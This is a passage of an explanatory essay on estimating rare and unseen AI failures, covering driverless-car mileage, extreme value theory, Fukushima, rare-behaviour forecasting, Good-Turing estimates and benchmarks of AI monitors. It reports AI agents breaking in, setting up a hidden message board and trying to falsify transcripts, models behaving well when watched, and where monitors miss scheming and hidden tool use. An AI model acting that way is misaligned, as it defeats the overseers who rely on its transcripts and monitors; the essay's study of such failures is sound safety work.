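The best-known version of the argument is about driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same formula as the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Google's cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million. To estimate such a rate to within 20 percent, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, over about 8.8 billion miles.

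Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That works out to about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of crashes in general found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

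Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths with human drivers, and it does not report deaths separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of zero deaths would barely be enough to show a lower rate with 95 percent confidence. Kalra and Paddock had expected that comparing deaths would take more miles than comparing injuries and crashes, for which they calculated that a few million miles could be enough.

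Waymo's miles are also limited to urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Other operators release few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Without a mileage figure, an outsider has no $n$ and can't calculate a bound, however few accidents a company reports. Outsiders have the same problem with an AI developer that publishes its incidents but not its number of sessions.

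### When sessions or conditions are not alike

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a system-safety mailing list, quotes Strigini's defence of the RAND calculation. Strigini considers the calculation's conclusion right if accident-free driving is the only evidence, but notes that it assumes the system and its use do not change. The rule of three also assumes independent trials, and AI agents can easily violate all of these assumptions.

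One agent's failure can make others more likely because agents often share prompts and tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also shared a message board. In an extreme case, sessions might come in groups of 100 that either all fail or all stay clean. A million clean sessions would then amount to only 10,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3 to 300 per million. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for correlated failures within conservative Bayesian inference. Their model uses a separate probability of failure for a run that follows a failed run, and the assessor states how confident they are that failures cluster this way.

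A clean record can be even more misleading when conditions change. In Anthropic's simulation of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Suppose a model fails at that rate when it has both an impossible task and an open route to the internet, and never otherwise. If only 1 session in a million has that combination, a million clean sessions would be unsurprising. If a new customer's work then raises the share to 1 percent, the failure rate rises to 8,200 per million sessions, even though the model hasn't changed. Attackers cause this kind of change deliberately by searching for an input that works and then repeating it.

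### After a model update

Strictly speaking, a new model starts again with $n = 0$. Littlewood and Strigini took a similar view of a much smaller change, a single bug fix. A bad fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much less reliable it could make the program. They saw no way to gain high confidence in the fix except to run the program for a long time without seeing it fail.

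A company might point to its history of safe updates instead. Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule to a similar argument, about development methods that had always worked before. After $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten safe updates, the chance that the eleventh introduces a serious fault would therefore be about 8 percent. This estimate is probably too low, because it treats all the updates as alike, and a new AI model may have abilities none of its predecessors had.

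Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases when it compares itself with human drivers, since splitting them would leave too little data for each. But when it decides whether to approve new software, it evaluates each release separately and relies on a safety case rather than that total. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to deploy. Salako and Muhammad describe statistical methods that apply evidence from one version to the next, but some of these require the assessor to assume that the new version is an improvement, which is often in doubt for a new AI model.

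After an update, the old record is still evidence about whatever stayed the same, such as the sandbox, the agents' permissions and the mix of customer tasks. The monitor's recall is less likely to stay the same, because a change of model can undo the monitor's calibration. An update may therefore change both $p$ and $r$.

The company can also release the new model in stages. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping" for driverless cars, in which a small early deployment limits the risk while evidence accumulates. The company might begin with a million clean test sessions and then make each stage as large as the whole record so far. The rule of three then caps the expected number of failures at about three per stage, and after seven doublings the record exceeds 100 million sessions. But under Laplace's prior, each of those stages has an even chance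 of at least one failure. That may be acceptable if a single failure does little harm, but a small first stage offers much less protection if one failure could be catastrophic.

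## Failures larger than any on record

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often failures happen, but it counts a failure once whether an agent deletes one customer's database or ten thousand. To estimate how large the worst failure could be, a developer has to extrapolate from the sizes of the failures on record. The usual tool is extreme value theory, which engineers and insurers use to plan for floods and storms larger than any they have seen.

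A circuit breaker that stops an agent once its losses pass 10,000 dollars will also trip for a loss of a million. But the developer must also decide how fast the breaker must act, how good the backups must be and how many false alarms to tolerate. These decisions all depend on how bad the worst case is.

### Block maxima, exceedances and return levels

Suppose a developer records the loss from every session. One method is to divide the record into equal blocks, such as months, and keep only the largest loss in each, called the block maximum. The central theorem of extreme value theory resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages tend toward a bell curve. If the block maxima, suitably rescaled, approach a fixed distribution as the blocks get longer, that distribution must be one of three types: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull.

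Block maxima waste data, because a bad month may contain three of the largest losses on record and the method keeps only one. The alternative is to keep every loss above some high level $u$ and study the exceedances, the amounts by which losses pass it. If $u$ is high enough, the exceedances of most common distributions approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

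Here $X$ is the loss, $y$ is the amount above $u$, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. The shape parameter $\xi$ matters most for extrapolation. If $\xi$ is negative, losses have a maximum, at $u + \sigma/|\xi|$. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, an exponential tail, so each equal increase in $y$ cuts the probability by the same factor. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is a power law and falls much more slowly. At $\xi = 1$ or above, the theoretical average loss is infinite, so the average of recorded losses does not converge to a finite value as the record grows.

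The fitted curve gives return levels. The $N$-event return level is the loss that one event in $N$ exceeds on average. If a share $\zeta$ of all events exceeds $u$, it is

$$x_N = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(N\zeta)^{\xi} - 1\right],$$

or $u + \sigma \ln(N\zeta)$ when $\xi = 0$. Banks use a similar quantity, value at risk, to set trading limits.

### How much the choice of tail matters

An exponential tail and a Pareto tail with exponent 2 can both imply that one event in 100 causes a loss of more than 10. For this Pareto tail, the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^2$, so $\xi = 1/2$.

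| Share of events with a larger loss | Exponential tail | Pareto tail, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 | 316 |
| 1 in a million | 30 | 1,000 |

The two tails also differ in how far losses go once they pass 10. With the exponential tail, losses above 10 average about 12 and have a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding 20. With the Pareto tail, they average 20 and have a 1 in 4 chance of exceeding 20. If losses arrive in a single step, before a circuit breaker can act, a developer who assumed the exponential tail but faced the Pareto tail would see an average overshoot past 10 nearly five times as large as planned.

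More data will eventually distinguish these two tails, but estimating $\xi$ precisely takes a lot of it. For large samples, the standard error of the usual estimate is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of exceedances. In 10,000 events from the Pareto tail, about 100 would exceed 10, so the standard error would be 0.15 and a 95 percent interval for $\xi$ would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even with the scale $\sigma$ known exactly, that interval would put the one-in-a-million loss, whose true value is 1,000, anywhere from about 140 to 9,900.

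### The tsunami design height at Fukushima

In 1966 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received permission to build the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant with a design tsunami height of 3.1 metres, the height that the tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake had reached at Onahama, a port about 50 kilometres to the south. TEPCO cut the coastal bluff down from about 35 metres to 10 for the first four reactors and put their seawater pumps at 4 metres. In 2002 it raised the estimated tsunami height to 5.7 metres, using a method based on known historical earthquakes, mostly from the previous 400 years. A 2009 update raised it to 6.1 metres.

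Older evidence suggested that a worse tsunami was possible. A Japanese chronicle describes a great tsunami in 869, known as the Jogan tsunami. From around 1990, geologists published studies of the sand it had left kilometres inland on the Sendai plain, north of the plant. Older layers suggested that such waves came roughly once in a thousand years. At that rate, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4 percent chance of being hit by one.

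In 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research body warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the coast, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. In 2008 TEPCO's staff and contractors calculated that such an earthquake could send a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A model of the 869 earthquake gave about 9 metres. Managers asked for further study and did not raise the defences. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of about 13 metres to the plant. It flooded the backup power supplies, and three reactors melted down.

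Fitting a better tail to the tide-gauge readings would probably not have helped, whatever the value of $\xi$. The largest of them came from an earthquake on the other side of the Pacific, while the 2011 tsunami came from a fault just offshore. Waves from distant earthquakes contain little information about waves from nearby ones.

Experts disagreed about the 2002 warning, so it is easy to be too harsh in hindsight. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable, reasoning that a wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out, because the actual tsunami was larger and came from more directions. But TEPCO could have guarded against flooding in other ways, such as moving backup power to higher ground. Another company had also originally estimated a tsunami of about 3 metres at its Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, but it built the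 plant at a height of 14.8 metres. The wave there was about 13 metres high, and the plant shut down safely.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

Unlike with tsunamis, a developer can measure how close a language model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such measurements to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. It starts with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to a given query shows a particular harmful behaviour. Queries with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million will both almost certainly look safe in an ordinary test, but the first is more dangerous.

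The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which spreads the probabilities out over the whole number line. It then assumes that the score has an exponential tail, the case $\xi = 0$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The forecaster fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To predict the highest score among $n$ queries in real use, the forecaster sets $S$ to $1/n$ and solves for the score, which gives $-(\log n + b)/a$.

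For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. A tenfold rise in the number of queries has halved the exponent. If the line is extended, each further tenfold rise halves the exponent again, so the worst query would have a probability of about $10^{-2}$ among 10,000 queries, $10^{-1}$ among 100,000 and $10^{-0.5}$, or 32 percent, among a million. The developer could make this forecast from a test in which the model probably never failed.

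Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models, using requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From at most 1,000 queries, they forecast results for up to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for the chance of at least one harmful answer. For comparison, they also extrapolated from a log-normal distribution fitted to all the test queries, not just the most dangerous ones. The table gives errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

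| Measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query's probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is large, a factor of about 50, but 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. The second row matters more for setting a threshold, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The log-normal baseline was too low more than twice as often.

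Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled many answers to each query and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts correctly predicted 75 percent of the time that the worst query would produce such instructions more often than not.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may put it to new uses. As one remedy, they suggest that a developer could keep measuring the highest elicitation probability during deployment and use the line to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. The developer could then decide when to stop the model based on how close it is to failing, without waiting for a failure.

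### What later tests found

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real prompts that a public collection of chatbot conversations marks as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the actual highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the predicted one. Each forecast used only 44 prompts, so larger samples might produce better forecasts.

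In their analysis, random variation in the top few scores usually makes the forecast too high, and curvature in the tail can push it either way. But if deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, the forecast is too low, sometimes by a lot. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

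This is the Fukushima problem again, and a more flexible curve does not solve it. A generalized Pareto curve can follow a tail that bends, but it is fitted only to inputs that appear in the test. A developer also cannot rule the problem out by checking that test queries resemble real ones overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in the tail.

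Forecasts can also be too high, which is the safer error. On the same collection of conversations, other quantities, such as reply length, were overestimated on average, probably because they have an upper limit and the straight line extends past it.

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast more accurate. They split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, then train the model to reduce the gap between forecast and outcome. In the password game, this cut the squared error about sixtyfold on new passwords and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error about threefold in a very small model. The training requires examples of the rare inputs or similar ones, so it cannot prepare a model for an attack nobody has thought of.

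Other researchers have worked on measuring elicitation probabilities more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. One model in the study gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. After 10,000 samples per request, it had answered 74 percent of them harmfully at least once.

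They use importance sampling, altering the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common and then correcting for the change. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, that answer counts for a hundredth as much. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by sampling from the original and putting more of the sampling budget into partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

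Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among queries they had held back, with good results. This test was easier than it sounds, because the held-back set was little more than twice the size of the first and both were random selections from 25 rewordings of each of the same 309 requests. Rewording alone could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a test with one version of each request can miss the version most likely to get a harmful answer.

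### Estimating tail risk from inside the network

All these methods begin with examples, but a failure may be too rare for anyone to find one, and a deceptive model might behave well whenever it suspects a test. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, proposes calculating the chance of a catastrophe from the network itself. The method starts with a description of the whole range of possible inputs, works out layer by layer how the network transforms that range, and ends with the probability that a catastrophe detector attached to the output would fire.

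A simple version treats the activations at each layer as if they followed a bell curve in many dimensions, described by their averages and how they vary together. A more ambitious version looks for meaningful features. In the organisation's example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 features are active at once. If each feature is independently active on 1 percent of inputs, the chance that all 20 are active is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling.

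The result of that calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the features are independent. If one unusual situation switched on all 20 features together, the true chance could be as high as 1 in 100. The approach also needs a detector that catches catastrophes reliably, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it does not know how to build one. When it published the proposal, the center's methods had not beaten importance sampling.

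It has since had a clear success in a much simpler setting. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied small, untrained networks with random weights. Their method tracks averages, variances and finer details of how activations depart from a bell curve. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30 percent. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no such event.

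Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random networks, and their method does not yet handle the structure that networks acquire in training. They also assume that inputs follow a simple mathematical formula, which real users' requests do not. If researchers overcome both limits, developers could train a model directly on the estimated probability of a catastrophe, teaching it to avoid one that never occurred in training.

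### When the calculation itself is wrong

A calculation that gives $10^{-40}$ raises the question of how likely the calculation is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a report on a catastrophic risk gives the probability of the catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Call the reported probability $q$, the chance that the argument is flawed $f$, and the chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed $c$. The full probability is then

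$$(1 - f)\,q + f c.$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure and almost all of the total risk.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would face retraction if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Experts make serious mistakes even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

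Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety study used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, below two in a billion per year. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a real gap. The safety case relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but if it had not survived, nobody would be here to observe that. The researchers repaired the argument, and the risk still came out very low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ for CERN's larger collider, the same figure as in the 20-feature example.

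In general, a flawed argument can overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction raises it. One objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel.

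A more serious difficulty is that $c$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is mostly guesswork, and the answer is proportional to it. The formula is more useful for identifying unreliable estimates than for producing new ones. For AI, it suggests that developers should put little weight on very small probabilities from a fitted tail. If a fit gives one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that the test lacked an important kind of input and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it did, the total is about 1 in 10,000. Refining the fit until it gave one in a trillion would barely change that total.

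A second argument helps more if it rests on different evidence, because both arguments would then have to fail. The safety case for CERN's collider has three arguments: that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any stable ones would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. For Fukushima, the sand on the Sendai plain was evidence independent of the tide gauge, and it disagreed with the gauge's record.

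## Failures of a kind not on record

A curve fitted to past database deletions can suggest how large the next deletion might be, but it contains no information about a type of failure that has never happened. Statisticians can estimate how often such failures will occur. Building a monitor that recognises them is harder, and network security engineers have been trying for decades.

### Risk, uncertainty and black swans

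The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can work out their probabilities, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting past cases, as a fire insurer does. Under uncertainty, they can't work out the probabilities because the situation is too unlike earlier ones to be counted with them. A developer that worries about deleted databases faces risk, even if it measures that risk badly, because it knows what to count. Later writers extended Knight's idea to cases where the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. For example, before May 2026, probably nobody's list included agents leaving each other notes in a software store.

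Nassim Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan* popularised the term "black swan" for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact and seems explicable afterwards. The term covers both risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense. A loss a hundred times the previous record may be a black swan to a developer who assumed an exponential tail, even though a heavier tail would have allowed for it. The term also covers a kind of failure that nobody had thought of, which no choice of tail could have included. Whether an event is a black swan also depends on the observer. The 2011 tsunami in Japan was much less of a surprise to the geologists who had studied the sand left by the tsunami of 869.

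### Estimating the chance of a new kind

Nobody can list the kinds of failure missing from a record, but the record itself contains evidence of how often they will appear. The method is called the Good–Turing estimate. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a record holds $n$ events, and $f_1$ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, then

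$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, suppose that a given event in the record had come last. It would have been of a new kind only if no other event in the record was of the same kind. This is true of a share $f_1/n$ of the events, so if the next event comes from the same source, it has about the same chance of being of a new kind. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected value of $f_1$ is $n \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives the chance that one event is of a kind absent from the other $n-1$.

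If a developer has 200 incidents on file and 14 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 14/200, or 7 percent. The chance of at least one new kind among the next ten incidents is about even. The count of 14 is partly luck, and a true chance of anywhere from about 3 to 11 percent for the next incident would be consistent with it.

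If those 200 incidents came from a million sessions, about 14 sessions per million would produce a new kind of incident. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per million for any one failure that has never occurred. The first figure can be higher because it covers all the unseen kinds of failure together, and many very rare kinds can add up to a substantial total.

The estimate doesn't measure severity. An agent that formats a report wrongly would count as one new kind if it were new, and so would one that shuts down a hospital's network. The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts incidents into kinds. It is 100 percent if the categories are so fine that every incident is unique, and it falls to zero if they are very broad. Anthropic's four break-ins would be a new kind if incidents were sorted by the conditions that led to them, but not if they were sorted by the model's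 faults, which Anthropic had seen before.

The most important assumption is that the next event comes from the same source as the past ones. After a model update, the 7 percent applies only to the old system, and there is no general way to correct it for the new one.

### Evidence from software fuzzing

Software testers have tried the estimate on a much larger scale. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see what breaks, and its users need to know when they can stop. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared them to ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. Each input corresponds to a specimen, and each path through the program's code to a species.

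In Böhme's example, a fuzzer ran for a week on an image-processing library without crashing it. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. An input that exposed a new bug would also count as taking a new path, so these figures are upper bounds on the chance that the next input reveals a new bug.

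The number of undiscovered paths proved harder to estimate than the chance of finding one. At 12 hours, Böhme's formula implied that the fuzzer had found 78 percent of about 6,400 paths. By the end of the week, the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

An AI developer could use the same approach before anything has gone wrong by counting kinds of behaviour instead of kinds of incident. For example, it could sort sessions by the sequence of tools the agent used and count the sequences that appeared only once. It could use that count to put an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new sequence. That limit would not cover harmful sessions in which the agent used its tools in a familiar order.

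Such a bound can be very loose, since most new behaviour is harmless. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) checked it on four programs with known bugs, and the Good–Turing estimate was on average between about 100 and 3,600 times the true risk. Part of the excess arises because a single input that reaches an unexplored part of a program may run a thousand new pieces of code, and the usual estimate counts every one. In one of their examples, this pushes the estimated "probability" above 10. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain something seen only once, which gives 0.03 in the same example. In their tests on real software, this method's median error was about a fifth of the usual estimate's.

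The same correction applies to incident files. The agents in OpenAI's July break-in also set up a message board and tried to falsify their transcripts. A developer that filed each of these as a separate new kind of failure would overestimate how often new kinds appear.

Underestimates are more dangerous, and they occur when the fuzzer adapts. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build later inputs from it, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" in this case. They designed new estimators to correct for this, but when Lee and Böhme tested one, its estimates were still too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs. New kinds of failure could similarly become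 more likely over time when agents build on each other's discoveries, as OpenAI's did, or when attackers refine attempts that almost worked.

### Known patterns and departures from normal

A developer who expects 7 percent of incidents to be new still has to build a monitor that can detect them. Security engineers distinguish detectors that match known patterns, often called signatures, from those that learn normal activity patterns and flag departures from them.

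*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that misbehave, includes a detector that relies only on pattern matching. It checks each step an agent takes against 847 text patterns from public catalogues of security weaknesses and attack techniques. Its alarms are easy to interpret because the reviewer can see which pattern matched, but it has no pattern for a new kind of failure.

*StepShield* also tests a hybrid that runs the patterns first and calls a language model only when they give no clear result. This saves money, but the hybrid could miss new failures if it treats a step that matches no pattern as clearly harmless.

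An anomaly detector needs no examples of failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* fits its monitors only to healthy runs, so in principle they can react to a failure that nobody has recorded. A classifier trained on labelled examples can recognise variations on known failures, but what it has learned about harm still comes from recorded incidents.

### Why anomaly detection struggled in real networks

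By 2010, researchers had spent more than two decades on anomaly detection for computer networks, but the systems companies ran relied almost entirely on signatures. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*.

One argument is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspect, which works only if those examples cover nearly everything normal. That coverage is difficult to achieve for network traffic because even basic measures, such as data volume and connection length, vary greatly over short periods.

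Unusual traffic may also be harmless. An alarm may show that a connection is odd without showing what it means, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. Whether the connection is a problem often depends on local rules, since a university may allow file sharing that a bank forbids. Somebody has to investigate, and mistakes are far more serious than in a field like product recommendations.

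Researchers also had trouble testing whether their detectors worked. Real traffic contains private information, so few organisations would share it, and simulated traffic could contain quirks that made the attacks easier to detect. Attackers could also study a detector and adapt to it. To improve the approach, Sommer and Paxson recommended that researchers aim at a narrow, well-defined threat and work out why a detector succeeds as well as how often.

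Later studies of AI monitors have found much the same problem with evaluation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets and scored them out of 100 on how well they ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Scores were 8 to 16.5 points lower when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training than when they came from the training datasets. Between 28 and 44 percent of the classifiers' most influential features were shortcuts that depended on the dataset.

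*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* found a larger drop. Its strongest detector ranked hijacked runs above honest ones 99.6 percent of the time when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but no detector beat chance when trained on one benchmark and tested on another. This was a severe test, because changing the benchmark also changed the tools, the attacks and the definition of a successful attack. Six of the eleven published evaluations that the study audited reported no test of this kind.

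Part of the problem was easier to fix. Some detectors used a placeholder for unfamiliar tools but had never learned how to handle it, because training included no unfamiliar tools. When fewer than about half of an agent's tool calls used familiar tools, detectors that had ranked lower overtook those that had ranked higher. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely removed this reversal. A developer can do this without knowing which new tools will appear, as long as it expects some.

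### Monitors tested on kinds of failure they had never seen

Commercial monitors are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because their developers have trained them on most known failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own. They fine-tuned language models of various sizes on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving seven kinds of failure out of the training data. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of familiar safe conversations.

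They also added anomaly detectors. The most effective single detector measures how far the model's internal activations for a conversation are from those for safe training conversations. The table shows recall for a mid-sized model with 9 billion parameters.

| Kind of failure | Trained monitor alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 91% | 91% |
| Trying to control the user | 83% | 88% |
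| Extreme flattery | 50% | 54% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) | 46% | 65% |
| Scheming | 37% | 48% |
| Hidden use of tools | 3% | 9% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 1% | 3% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 2% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31% | 38% |

Results varied widely around this average. The monitor did nearly as well on attempts to control the user as on familiar failures, but it missed almost every failure involving tools or code. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and counted as safe, so the monitor seems to have learned that they are harmless.

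The anomaly detector raised recall modestly, from 39 to 45 percent averaged over all eight rows, including familiar failures. Feng and colleagues got almost the same recall, 44 percent, from the trained monitor alone by raising the false-alarm budget from 1 to 2 percent. In a different family of models, a small monitor with two anomaly detectors matched a monitor without them that was about 20 times its size. But in the largest model of the family in the table, the same two detectors raised average recall on the unfamiliar kinds only from 32.9 to 33.3 percent, perhaps because the training settings did not suit a model that large.

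The 1 percent budget also held only for familiar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the monitor with the anomaly detector flagged 98 percent of them, while the monitor alone flagged none. This is another example of the semantic gap. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's examples of normal ones, it flagged 7.6 percent, with no loss of average recall. A developer can therefore reduce such false alarms with few examples, but only after somebody has reviewed the flagged conversations and correctly judged them harmless.

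Feng and colleagues also tested whether a more varied record would help. For each kind of failure, they trained one monitor on the other six kinds. They compared it with six monitors, each trained on one of those kinds, which together caught a failure if any of them flagged it. In the smallest model of the family, training one monitor on all six kinds raised recall from 36 to 70 percent on scheming and from 8 to 23 percent on hidden use of tools. It cut recall from 17 to 8 percent on lying about tools, and did slightly worse on jailbreaks and flattery. A longer and more varied incident file may help a monitor catch some unseen kinds of failure, but a developer cannot easily tell in advance which ones.

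These monitors were small, and their training was deliberately narrow. Commercial monitors have been trained on far more kinds of failure, so 31 percent is not an estimate of their recall on new kinds.

### General-purpose models as monitors

A general-purpose language model with written instructions might be better at detecting new kinds of failure, because the instructions can describe harm in general terms. One such monitor, AlignmentCheck, checks whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set, a test that applies to any tool and any attack. In the study where the transferred detectors did no better than chance, AlignmentCheck ranked hijacked runs above honest ones 93 percent of the time without training on either benchmark. Most of its alarms would still be false if attacks were rare.

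Feng and colleagues also tested a prompted model, whose average recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds was about 14 percent, less than half that of the trained monitor. The main problem was that the model sometimes gave safe conversations very bad scores, so the researchers had to set a strict threshold to stay within the false-alarm budget. Five models of other sizes and families caught no cases of these kinds. But these models were small and had no specialised safety data in their training, so the result is weak evidence about the large models that companies would use.

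Comparisons of commercial products are more favourable to general models. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that capable general models with a very simple prompt consistently beat five specialised products, and concluded that none of the five was good enough for high-stakes use. A newer benchmark, *BELLS-O* (2026), had more mixed results. General models were best at detecting jailbreaks, specialised ones matched them on ordinary harmful content, and two specialised detectors were best at detecting hidden instructions that hijack a model. Within a family of models, newer or larger versions mostly raised fewer false alarms but did not catch much more. Fewer false alarms would still let a developer lower the threshold and catch more within the same budget, if the monitor's scores are fine-grained enough.

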